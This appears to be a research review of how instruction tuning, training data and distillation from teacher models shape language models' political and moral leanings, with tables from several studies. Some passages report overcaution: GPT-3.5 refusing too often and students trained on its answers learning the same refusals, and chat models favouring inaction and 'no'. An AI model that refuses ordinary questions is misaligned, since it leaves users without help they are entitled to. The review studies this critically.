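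| Model | | Neutral answers | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, only support and oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | base | 3.1% | 60.8% | 67.8% |
| | tuned | 22.1% | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 0% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| | tuned | 11.4% | 61.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | base | 5.1% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| | tuned | 16.2% | 54.2% | 70.3% |

Neutral answers became more common in every family after instruction tuning. Agreement across all answers rose only in Llama. Among answers that took a side, it rose in all three families, by 0.4 points in Gemma, 3.8 in Llama and 7.3 in Qwen. If tuning organises a model's stances, the effect here is modest. Osman and colleagues suspect that neutral answers increased because developers try to keep their models out of politics.

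Tam found the same tendency, but stronger. Her tuned model continued every political opening with balanced text, and introduced abortion as "a complex and sensitive topic" before listing arguments on both sides. She also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text, then measured where her 84 prompts fell along it in both versions. The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253, and the tuned model's only from −0.011 to 0.388. Because the direction comes from the tuned model, she warns against reading the base model's scores as degrees of partisanship. She concludes that tuning leaves the model's knowledge of partisanship intact but keeps it from affecting what the model writes.

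She goes too far in suggesting that the left lean in other studies may be an artefact of tests that forbid a balanced answer. The models that Faulborn and colleagues tested answered mostly in their own words and still leaned left, and Tam's unfinished sentences do not ask for an opinion. The results are consistent if tuning teaches a model both to give balanced answers and to take certain stances when a question does not allow balance. Llama 3.1 may be an example, since the 8B version balanced its arguments when it could write freely and the 70B version moved left when it had to answer in one word. A student model could learn either behaviour from its teacher.

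### Moral judgment before and after tuning

Few studies have made comparable measurements of moral judgment. The most direct is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), a series of experiments that gave realistic dilemmas to people and to four chat models. It found that the models strongly favored inaction and tended to answer "no". A model contradicts itself if, for example, it answers "no" when asked whether to leave a call to help a roommate and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

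404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the sizes of these biases. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two ways of asking, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average when it meant changing nothing, and about half the time when it meant taking action.

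*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a final experiment comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat version showed both biases strongly and the other two did not. The base model may look unbiased only because its answers are erratic. Centaur's result is more informative, because Centaur also went through further training and did not end up with the biases. The biases evidently depend on what a model is tuned on, not just on whether it is tuned.

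Maier attributes these biases to the attempt to match what the company and its users consider good behaviour for a chatbot. That is plausible, but the chat version and Centaur differ in everything about their tuning, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of users' preferences. The biases could also distort a test of moral leanings, even though they don't themselves favour one set of values, because a model that tends to say no will reject statements from both sides.

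Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven base models with their tuned versions, mainly by examining the models' internal activity. For each of the five moral foundations, such as care, they looked for a direction in that activity that separates scenarios about the foundation from other scenarios. They then checked whether the direction also identified Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundation. It did for every foundation in every base model, though sometimes only slightly better than chance.

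Tuning changed the model families internally in different ways. Llama 3.1 8B separated care more sharply after tuning, Mistral 7B separated sanctity more sharply, and Qwen 2.5 7B separated all five foundations less sharply. When the researchers artificially strengthened a foundation's direction, the effect on Llama 3.1 8B's questionnaire answers was more than three times as large after tuning as before, while in the Qwen models it was two to four times smaller. These differences are weak evidence about whether the models' moral verdicts converged, because a model can distinguish care from loyalty without favouring either.

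Other evidence is less direct. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that chat models differ systematically by provider in how much weight they give each moral foundation. This is consistent with an effect of tuning, but the author declines to make a strong claim, and providers also use different pretraining text.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. These effects were much weaker in base models. The paper also cites work in which models showed little prejudice when a prompt mentioned race openly but much more when only dialect hinted at it, particularly after tuning on human feedback. A test that names its subject openly may therefore measure what tuning has trained the model to say about that subject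 and miss how the model treats it elsewhere.

### Which part of tuning is responsible?

Tuning combines training on example answers, training on judgments of which answer is better, and often special training on sensitive requests. Comparing a model before and after tuning measures only their combined effect. Potter and colleagues say they do not know which component increased the lean towards Biden. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the shift they found to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training against a reward model, as OpenAI did with PPO), but they did not test the two separately.

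The Llama result narrows the possible causes slightly. According to Tam, Meta tuned Llama 3.1 without any reinforcement learning. It used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and rejection sampling, in which the developer generates several answers to a prompt and trains the model on the best. Llama 3.1 70B still moved left, so PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, is not necessary for such a shift. The example answers, the preference judgments or both could have caused it.

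Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version also doesn't show who supplied the answers used for tuning, since answers from ChatGPT and from like-minded contractors could move the model equally far to the left. Telling these cases apart requires varying the source of the answers, as the comparison with Centaur roughly did.

A base model may already have picked up part of a chat model's leaning from text on the web. Subtracting the base model's score from the instruction-tuned version's score would then remove some of the chat model's influence. For example, the base version of Qwen1.5 72B chose Biden 100 times out of 100. It could have learned this from text by journalists, social media users or an earlier chat model, and only examining its training text could show which.

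## Political content of the training text

Few developers publish the text their models learn from. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training text of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose developers do. They chose models whose pretraining corpora do not overlap, so a leaning found in all three cannot come from one shared collection of documents. OLMo 3's developers have also released its tuning data, so researchers can compare its pretraining text with the text that turned the base model into a chat model.

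### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

The corpora are too large to label in full, so Ceron and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 3, and 200,000 from most of the others. They used all of the roughly 255,000 documents in the DPO data. They excluded code and mathematics collections and any documents not in English.

Two chat models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one label was left and the other right, the document got Gemma's. "Neutral" covers both balanced political writing and the large amount of text unrelated to politics.

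| Text | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, second pretraining stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO data | OLMo 3, tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

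Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus. Among the pretraining corpora, the ratio is highest in the Pile, which dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Training text can therefore lean left without containing chat model output, which is the strongest argument for the pretraining explanation.

The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents rises from 1.77 in Dolma 3 to 6.28 in the SFT data because right-leaning documents become much rarer. They make up 36% of the documents that take a side in Dolma 3 and 14% in the SFT data. Left-leaning documents also make up a smaller share of all documents in the SFT data than in Dolma 3, but their share falls less. The previous version, OLMo 2, shows the same pattern, with a ratio of about 2.8 in its main corpus and 11.8 in its SFT data.

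### Can chat models label this text fairly?

The labellers are chat models with leanings of their own. Like the judges in Aldahoul and colleagues' study, they might understate a lean to the left, and they might also miss conservative opinions. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three language models labelled tweets about abortion. According to the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but with a neutral prompt the models labelled only 28% to 44% as opposed and many of the others as taking no stance.

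Ceron and colleagues tested their two labellers against human judgments of 2,923 news articles. The labellers identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Their left-leaning labels were correct 83% of the time, and their right-leaning labels 80% of the time. Those rates imply about 1.4 articles labelled left-leaning for each one labelled right-leaning, compared with a true ratio of 1.8. On a smaller set of 145 documents from OLMo's pretraining text, the implied ratio was about 1.0, compared with a true ratio of 1.3. In both tests the labellers understated the left-leaning majority, so their own political leanings probably did not create the skew in the pretraining text.

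The figure for the SFT data is less certain, because neither test included conversations with a chat model. The smaller test also had no neutral documents, so it could not measure how often the labellers mark neutral documents as political. Such errors matter a lot when so few documents are political. If the labellers wrongly marked 1% of the neutral SFT documents as left-leaning, the true ratio would be about 3.6 instead of 6.3.

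A second check looks at where documents came from. Ceron and colleagues used the human labels to class 94 American news outlets as left- or right-leaning, then searched for their web addresses in three of the pretraining corpora. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matching documents. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so drawing equally from every outlet would have given nearly the same result. The check also can't cover the tuning data, which has no web addresses.

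### Comparing the text with the models' answers

A skewed corpus is only a possible cause. Ceron and colleagues scored models and their training text on eight policies to see whether their stances were similar. The left generally supports four of these policies (a larger welfare state, an open foreign policy, environmental protection and a liberal society) and opposes the other four (free-market economics, tight public budgets, restrictive migration policy, and law and order).

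The study tested the models on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for the welfare state. Each statement had six versions, including a negated and a reversed one. Each version was combined with 12 instructions, and 30 answers were sampled for each combination, giving 2,160 answers per statement. Their average gives a score from −1 (always opposes the policy) to +1 (always supports it).

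GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each training document supported or opposed each policy. A policy's score is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents that supported it and O is the number that opposed it. In OLMo 2's main corpus, for example, 1,513 documents supported environmental protection and 376 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.60. On average, 78% of the stances GPT-5.4 mini reported matched the human labels, though only 69% did for law and order.

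The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, with r averaging 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with a dataset used to train it (an r of 1 would be a perfect correlation). Five of the pairings involve versions of OLMo 3, so they are not independent confirmations. Each correlation is also calculated from only eight points. The 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2 and −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia, so the Pythia result is consistent with no correlation.

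Even a precise correlation of 0.88 would be weaker evidence than it appears, because of how the policies are worded. Any text or model that leans left on all eight will have four positive scores and four negative ones. If every score is either strong (±0.6) or weak (±0.2), and the policies on which the model is strong are unrelated to those on which the text is strong, the correlation is still 0.8. So most of the reported figure could come from the already known fact that text and models both lean left on most issues.

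The correlation also cannot show which text shaped a model. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and The Pile at 0.997, so Falcon 2's answers must resemble The Pile, which it did not train on, about as closely as they resemble RefinedWeb, which it did. Ceron and colleagues call their result "associative rather than causal". Testing for causation would require changing the corpus, retraining the model and checking whether its stances changed.

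Pythia has the weakest correlation, 0.66, although it should offer the cleanest evidence for the pretraining explanation, since its corpus predates ChatGPT and it has had no tuning. Many of its answers were also invalid. It leans slightly towards restrictive migration policy, although its corpus contains more documents against such policy than for it.

### Faint leanings in base models

Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leans the same way as its tuned versions on the eight policies, though the lean is not significant on two of them. Other researchers found base models close to the political centre. Both results can be right, partly because the studies used different questions. A model may answer European voting statements about childcare and energy differently from the Political Compass or American survey questions.

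The number of answers also affects whether a leaning can be detected. A base model that gave the left-wing answer 55% of the time would have a net score of 0.10. On a single run of a 62-question quiz, chance would typically move that score by about 0.13, so the model would look like a centrist. With 2,160 answers to one statement, chance would move it by only about 0.02 if the answers were independent. They are not fully independent, since many share a wording, but repetition on this scale can still reveal a leaning that a quiz would miss and that a user who asked the question once would hardly notice.

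Opposing stances can also cancel out in an overall score. They would for Pythia, which slightly favours both a larger welfare state and restrictive migration policy. More than a third of the partisan documents in Dolma 3 lean right, so a base model is trained on plenty of text from either side. This fits the contradictory continuations that Tam collected from Llama.

Still, these faint scores call for caution, because Ceron and colleagues average only over the statements a model answered, and those may not be typical. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings, recorded refusals from the OLMo 3 base model on more than 80% of its items.

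Chat models had some influence on OLMo 3's base model too. According to *Olmo 3*, the second pretraining stage included instruction examples and reasoning traces because they improved the base model's test results. The text from that stage has the lowest ratio in the table, 1.66, so the table shows no sign that this material made the text more left-leaning.

### Who wrote OLMo 3's tuning data?

The jump in the SFT data is relevant to transfer only if chat models wrote that data, and they wrote most of it. *Olmo 3* lists 2.15 million SFT examples by source, and many of the sources come from an earlier project described in *Tulu 3* (2024). Together, the two papers identify the models that wrote at least 934,000 of the answers, or 43%.

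| Examples | Number | Model that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat conversations | 302,406 | GPT-4.1, replacing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Tool use | 227,579 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models |
| Invented mathematics problems | 219,937 | GPT-4o |
| Science questions | 99,268 | QwQ-32B |
| WildGuardMix safety prompts | 49,373 | GPT-4o |
| Invented Python problems | 34,999 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

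About 97,000 examples, or 5%, came from volunteers, the developers or older collections of language tasks. Almost three-quarters of the rest is mathematics, puzzles and code, where politics seldom comes up.

Political material is much more likely to appear in the general conversations, where OpenAI's models wrote most of the responses. Ai2's *Open data* explains that WildChat was collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in exchange for their conversations. OLMo 3's developers kept the users' requests and had GPT-4.1 write new answers. WildChat supplied 302,406 conversations, and the volunteers only 7,132. So if the SFT data leans left, OpenAI's models probably wrote much of the left-leaning text.

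However, what those models wrote may be refusals of offensive requests rather than political argument, since prominent topics among the partisan SFT documents have keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respectful". A chat model that declines to write a joke about an ethnic group could easily count as supporting minority rights, and hence a liberal society. The policy of a liberal society accounts for 58% of all the stances found in OLMo 2's SFT data, compared with 28% in its main corpus. Leaving it out cuts the SFT data's ratio of left-wing to right-wing stances from 11.5 to 5.6. That is still more than twice the main corpus's ratio of 2.3, so such refusals explain much of the increase, but not all of it.

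Before the SFT stage whose data Ceron and colleagues sampled, OLMo 3's developers had already tuned the model to reason step by step. That earlier stage used 45.4 billion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 3.4 billion in the later one. DeepSeek R1 wrote the chat and safety answers in the earlier data, so if the tuned model's stances came from a teacher, DeepSeek R1 is a candidate as well as GPT-4.1. Nobody has yet measured the leaning of the answers DeepSeek R1 wrote.

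Chat models wrote both answers in each comparison in the DPO data. In many pairs, one answer came from a large Qwen 3 model and the other from a tiny one, as in the reasoning version's data. For other pairs, a GPT model picked the best and worst answers from a pool. If both answers lean left to the same degree, training on the pair doesn't push the model left or right, so a ratio of 4.46 is weak evidence of how this stage changed OLMo 3's politics.

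The SFT figures are consistent with teachers passing on a leaning, but they compare chat-model answers with web pages, which differ in many other ways, including purpose, politeness and subject. People paid by a developer to answer the same WildChat requests, and told to be helpful and inoffensive, might also have written very little that leans right. Without such answers to compare with GPT-4.1's, there is no way to tell how much of the jump from 1.77 to 6.28 reflects the teacher's influence and how much reflects the ordinary conventions of a polite assistant.

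## Students trained on answers written by chat models

Labelling a training set shows only what a model could learn from it. To find out what models did learn, Bhatia and colleagues trained them on two popular sets of answers from OpenAI's models and tested them along the way. The sets were Alpaca, which text-davinci-003 wrote, and the original version of WildChat, with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

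### Neutral students and supportive students

The researchers began with four base models, two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of each on 255,751 English conversations from WildChat and another copy on 46,801 examples from Alpaca, making three passes through the data for each copy.

The researchers saved the models at regular intervals and gave each saved version 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions came from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. The models answered each question five times in their own words, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000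 answers.

Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Across the other models and topics, WildChat also generally produced more neutral students and Alpaca more supportive ones. Later preference optimization with standard data changed these stances very little.

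The WildChat student came close to its most neutral point after 9% of its training, or about 69,000 conversations, which is more than the whole Alpaca set. But the researchers saved this model only once every 64,000 conversations, so the change could have happened well before their first measurement.

To measure the stances in the training data, they also searched each set for examples close in meaning to the test questions and had GPT-4o label those in the same way. In WildChat, 72.3% of the matching examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive, so each student moved toward the most common stance in its data. The students did no worse than before on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the neutral answers are unlikely to have come from a damaged model.

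### A habit of not answering

Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples. The chat model had more or less refused in 62% of them and given a balanced answer in the other 38%. If that sample is typical, refusals make up about 45% of the WildChat examples that resemble the test questions. The researchers trace the refusals to GPT-3.5, which had a reputation for refusing too often.

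So a student can learn from its teacher to avoid questions. This matters for explaining the shared leaning, because GPT-3.5 comes out on the libertarian left when a test presses it to choose an answer. A student that copies GPT-3.5's refusals may look more neutral in conversation than GPT-3.5 does on such a test. This experiment did not check whether the student would also give the same answers when pressed to choose.

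The Alpaca students show that supervised fine-tuning does not by itself make a model neutral. Osman and colleagues found more neutral answers after tuning in all three model families they compared, probably because of what those developers put in their tuning data.

It is harder to say what the Alpaca students learned, because "support" here means support for the topic as named. Supporting immigration or action on climate change is a left-wing stance in most countries, but supporting the death penalty usually is not. A model that becomes more supportive of everything has therefore become more agreeable rather than more left-wing. Bhatia and colleagues suspect something like this happened, since other researchers have found that training sets written by models tend to be too agreeable.

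Llama 3 3B may also have had an unexpressed pro-immigration leaning since pretraining. Alpaca would then have taught it to answer directly, and WildChat would have taught it to hold back. The two students would differ in how readily they state a stance, and neither would have learned its stance on immigration from a teacher. The results are stronger evidence that students pick up neutrality from their training data than that they pick up support for immigration.

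### Two datasets are not two teachers

The experiment also isn't a clean comparison of two teachers, because WildChat and Alpaca differ in much more than the models that wrote the answers. WildChat has over five times as many examples. Its prompts come from real users, who argue, ask vague questions and bring up politics. Alpaca's prompts are mostly well-defined tasks that text-davinci-003 generated.

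A prompt can determine the stance of the teacher's answer. Almost any chat model will write a supportive paragraph if asked for one on the benefits of renewable energy, while most will decline to write a rant about immigrants. GPT-4o labelled whole conversations, including the requests, so the figures of 72.3% and 67% reflect both the teachers' tendencies and what people (or text-davinci-003) had asked for.

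OLMo 3's developers had GPT-4.1 write new answers to the WildChat prompts, which provides part of the material for a better test. Training one copy of a base model on the old answers and another on the new ones would show how much of the neutrality came from GPT-3.5 and how much from the users' questions.

### Earlier tests of Alpaca

Researchers had been testing Alpaca itself since 2023. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) placed 14 language models on the Political Compass, including Alpaca and its base model, LLaMA. The paper focused mainly on how older models such as BERT differed from the GPT series, not on how tuning had changed Alpaca. Even a clear shift from LLaMA's position towards text-davinci-003's would have shown only that the two models had become more alike, not what caused the change.

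Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared Alpaca and its teacher on moral and causal judgments in *MoCa*. They took 206 short stories from 24 cognitive science papers and had 25 people answer a yes-or-no question about each. The question was whether an act was permissible in the 62 moral stories, such as causing one death to save several people, and who or what brought something about in the 144 causal stories. In one causal story, Billy joins Suzy on a merry-go-round horse that he isn't allowed on, and it breaks under their combined weight. Most people say Billy caused it to break.

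A model matches people on a story if both lean clearly towards yes, both lean clearly towards no, or both are close to evenly split. A second measure, the AUC, covers only the stories on which people mostly agreed. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a story where most people said yes than to one where most said no, so guessing would score 0.5.

| | Moral: match | Moral: AUC | Causal: match | Causal: AUC |
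|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (teacher) | 20.2% | 0.61 | 41.3% | 0.67 |
| Alpaca 7B (student) | 32.3% | 0.45 | 32.3% | 0.51 |

Alpaca seems to agree with people on the moral stories more than its teacher does, but its AUC suggests that it was guessing. People were divided on 29 of the 62 stories, and a model matches them on those by being unsure. The teacher was usually confident, often in answers that people disagreed with. Alpaca probably matched people better because its answers were less extreme.

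Training on 52,000 examples of text-davinci-003's writing did not give Alpaca its teacher's ability to tell these cases apart. But Nie and colleagues measured how well each model agreed with people, not with the other model, so their scores can't show whether Alpaca shared any of its teacher's particular verdicts. Their main comparison also leaves out LLaMA, which would have shown what Alpaca's judgments were like before tuning. Alpaca is also small compared with its teacher, and may have been too weak to judge the stories well.

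### One set of prompts, two teachers

Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, came closer to the right design. They had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B answer the same 52,000 Alpaca prompts, then trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral on each set of answers. This made six student-teacher pairs, including two in which a model learned from its own answers.

None of their tests is about politics, but some measure social bias and toxicity, which a teacher might pass on in the same way. The bias test, BBQ, uses questions that the accompanying text doesn't settle and measures how much the model relies on stereotypes, where 0 means no bias. In the toxicity test, the model continues each of 300 offensive openings 25 times, and its score reflects the worst continuations. The results for Llama 2 13B are the most useful because it was never trained on its own answers.

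| Measure | Llama 2 13B before | Teacher: Llama 2 7B | Its student | Teacher: Mixtral | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias: age | 29.1 | 20.3 | 22.0 | 24.9 | 30.4 |
| Bias: gender | 13.3 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Bias: race | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Bias: religion | 6.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Bias: disability | 7.7 | 5.7 | 13.9 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| Bias: nationality | 8.8 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
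| Toxicity | 64.2 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 65.2 | 80.5 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 199 | 197 | 257 | 148 | 285 |

Comparing each student only with its own teacher gives confusing results. Bias about disability nearly doubled in the student of Llama 2 7B, although the teacher had less of it than the student had before training. The same student's gender bias fell almost to its teacher's level, but most of that drop had nothing to do with which teacher wrote the answers, because gender bias fell nearly as far in the student of Mixtral.

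The difference between the two students is more informative. Llama 2 7B was the less biased teacher in all six categories, and its student was the less biased student in five. This suggests that bias passed from teacher to student, but the effect is small. The teachers differ by 4.5 points on average and the students by 1.4, and the difference between the students falls to roughly zero when the age category is excluded.

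Toxicity did not transfer from teacher to student in this case. The student's toxicity rose by about 15 points with one teacher and 16 with the other, to well above the level of either teacher, and was slightly higher with the less toxic one. Toxicity rose in five of the six pairs, all except Llama 2 7B trained on its own answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to an earlier suggestion that further training on harmless, useful tasks makes models lose some of their safety training. If so, the extra training caused the rise, not anything in the teachers' answers. Similarly, a model that had learned to give balanced answers to political questions might lose that habit when trained on recipes and grammar exercises, whatever the teacher's politics.

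Even the length of a teacher's answers does not always carry over to its student. Alpaca's developers thought their model's answers were short because its teacher's were. But Llama 2 7B averaged 197 tokens on the test prompts and Mixtral averaged 148, and after Llama was trained on Mixtral's answers, its average rose to 330. Mixtral may have written longer answers to the Alpaca prompts, which were used for training, than to the test prompts. The student would then have copied the teacher's answers in the training set, which can differ from the teacher's results on a test.

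The models' preference between answers did move towards the teacher every time. The researchers also used Llama 2 7B and Mixtral as judges that pick the better of two answers. After training on answers from either model family, both judges chose that family's answers more often, by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points. The starting model still mattered more than the training data, and the researchers think overcoming that would take much more data and longer training.

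### What the text says and who wrote it

If students learn from what is in the training set, changing its content should change them even when the teachers stay the same. Shimabucoro and colleagues tested this too. They had five models continue about 51,000 openings, a fifth of them fairly toxic, and trained Llama 2 7B on the least toxic continuation of each. Its toxicity score fell from 71.7 to 42.7, but only to 70.5 when they picked continuations from the same five models at random. Training Llama 2 7B on the least toxic of ten of its own continuations also lowered the score, to 50.7.

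Rozado trained three versions of GPT-3.5 on different political writing. For LeftWingGPT he used articles from magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, and excerpts from books by left-leaning writers such as Joseph Stiglitz. For RightWingGPT he used *National Review*, *The American Conservative* and writers such as Thomas Sowell. For DepolarizingGPT he used the work of a think tank that tries to reconcile left and right. He also trained each version on answers to political questions that he had GPT-3.5 write from the left, from the right or in the think tank's conciliatory style.

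Each version moved to its intended position on the political tests. GPT-3.5 was both the student and the teacher that wrote the model-written part of all three training sets. Although GPT-3.5 itself leaned left, the conservative answers it wrote on instruction were part of a training set that successfully moved the student to the right. A left-leaning model can therefore serve as a conservative teacher if it follows an instruction to write conservative answers.

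Rozado did not train separate models on the magazine text and on GPT-3.5's answers, so the human writing may have caused most of the shift. Human writing alone can shift a model's leanings. When Feng and colleagues further trained RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, on posts from left-leaning Reddit forums, its social score on the Political Compass went from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most of their other training sets shifted the models much less, and more data and longer training did not push them to the extremes.

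These experiments show that the teacher's name is less useful for predicting a student's leanings than it seems. Two developers could both use GPT-4.1 and end up with students that lean differently, because one kept its political answers and the other filtered them out, or because their users asked about different things. A teacher's leaning matters most when its answers touch on politics and nobody tells it which side to take. Researchers have altered the teachers themselves to test whether the leaning also passes to students when the answers contain no politics.

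### What students fail to pick up

The students in all these experiments learned from written answers. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, found that a student can miss something important even when it learns from its teacher's output probabilities, which carry much more information.

The researchers studied "bias" in a technical sense, meaning a model's reliance on shortcuts in its data. For example, an image classifier may label a bird as a waterbird because there is water in the background, and then fail on a duck in a field. The researchers trained teacher models with methods meant to prevent this, then distilled them into smaller student models of the same kind. The students agreed with their teachers fairly well on familiar examples, but often disagreed on examples where the shortcut fails. They also generally relied on shortcuts more than their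 teachers did. Students kept more of their teachers' resistance to shortcuts when the two models were similar in size. A bigger teacher did not reliably help. With ordinary training, moving the smallest student to a larger teacher widened its performance gap between familiar and difficult examples from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

This is only an analogy, because the experiments used small language models and image classifiers and studied shortcuts rather than political leanings. But developers also make a chat model even-handed by training it against an easier behavior. A student model might copy that even-handedness on common questions about abortion or taxes but fail to apply it to a local controversy missing from the training set.

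*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect that a student can do as well as its teacher on ordinary tasks but differ from it in truthfulness or ethics. The training set covers only part of what the teacher does and contains few moral questions, and a small student can learn mainly the most common patterns.

Shubham and colleagues experimented with repairing students' moral preferences, using pairs of good and bad statements, such as borrowing money and paying it back versus never returning it. The largest improvement in their ethics measure was about 8.6%, in a version of GPT-2 with 760 million parameters, and that model's ability to predict ordinary text worsened by only 1.3%. This shows that a model's moral preferences can shift with hardly any effect on its general performance, so good results on ordinary tasks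 don't show that a student has kept its teacher's values. It is less clear how much the students had lost in the first place, because the researchers compared each one with its repaired version and not with its teacher.

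## Labelling guidelines and preference labels as the common cause

If the shared-guidelines explanation is right, developers who never used each other's models could still produce models with similar leanings. Rozado, who raised this possibility, suggested that a model might learn cultural expectations that are not openly political and then extend them to politics through associations that nobody has identified.

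### From good manners to policy

In this explanation, a developer asks annotators for helpful, harmless and respectful answers. The annotators write or rank answers with that in mind, for example by favouring a polite refusal when a user asks for a joke about immigrants. Training then makes respectful language about immigrants more likely in general, including in answers about whether a country should admit fewer of them. People who write warmly about immigrants probably tend to support immigration, so the model's answers end up supporting it too.

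The step from manners to policy views is the least certain part of this explanation. It also depends on pretraining, because the link between warm language and a policy comes from the web text rather than the annotators. Even if the guidelines caused the shift, the pretraining text would determine its direction.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a conversation in which a norm for talking to people seems to become a position on foreign policy. A user asks an early Anthropic assistant whether more developed nations should use their economic and military power to "civilize" the rest. The assistant replies that "all nations should be treated equally and with respect" and that no country may impose its values by force. But this is a single conversation, and the model might have given the same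 answer without training on the annotators' preferences.

Luca Rettenberger, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, suggests that models lean left because developers train them to be as uncontroversial as possible, and right-leaning views are often more contentious. His team gave five models the statements from a German voting-advice quiz, and all five aligned more closely with left-wing parties. Their answers were more neutral in English than in German. If annotators had taught the models caution mainly in English, that would explain the difference in neutrality, but not why the answers leaned left in German, where the caution was weaker.

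### What the written rules ask for

OpenAI published part of the instructions it gave the contractors who worked on InstructGPT. Under these instructions, answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Harmless answers treat people with "kindness, respect and consideration" and avoid "biased language against a particular group". In borderline cases, contractors should consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the answer should correct the false premise. The published part contains no instructions about which side to take on a policy.

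These excerpts come from the instructions for the final evaluation of the models. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while they were producing the training data, so the rule most likely to have political side effects had lower priority when it could have affected the model.

At Anthropic, by contrast, Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". For helpfulness, crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the one to avoid. Anthropic later wrote down some of its rules for a model to apply. One example in Anthropic (2023) begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"

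The two companies' guidelines share broad aims but differ greatly in detail. OpenAI wrote definitions and examples, and its researchers answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic relied on common sense. If the exact wording of guidelines determined a model's politics, the two approaches should have produced noticeably different models. A shared leaning would have to come from the broad aims, or from how annotators at both companies interpreted them.

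### The annotators' own views

The less a guideline specifies, the more the annotators' own opinions matter. Little is known about those opinions. Of OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors, 19 answered an anonymous survey, but the published results include nothing about their politics. Most respondents were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, so American party labels would have suited few of them.

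OpenAI also chose its contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, including political text, and rank answers much as the researchers did. The researchers' judgments could therefore influence the data through the choice of contractors as well as through the written rules. The selected contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and contractors hired without this screening agreed on 77%, so the screening did not create an unusually like-minded group.

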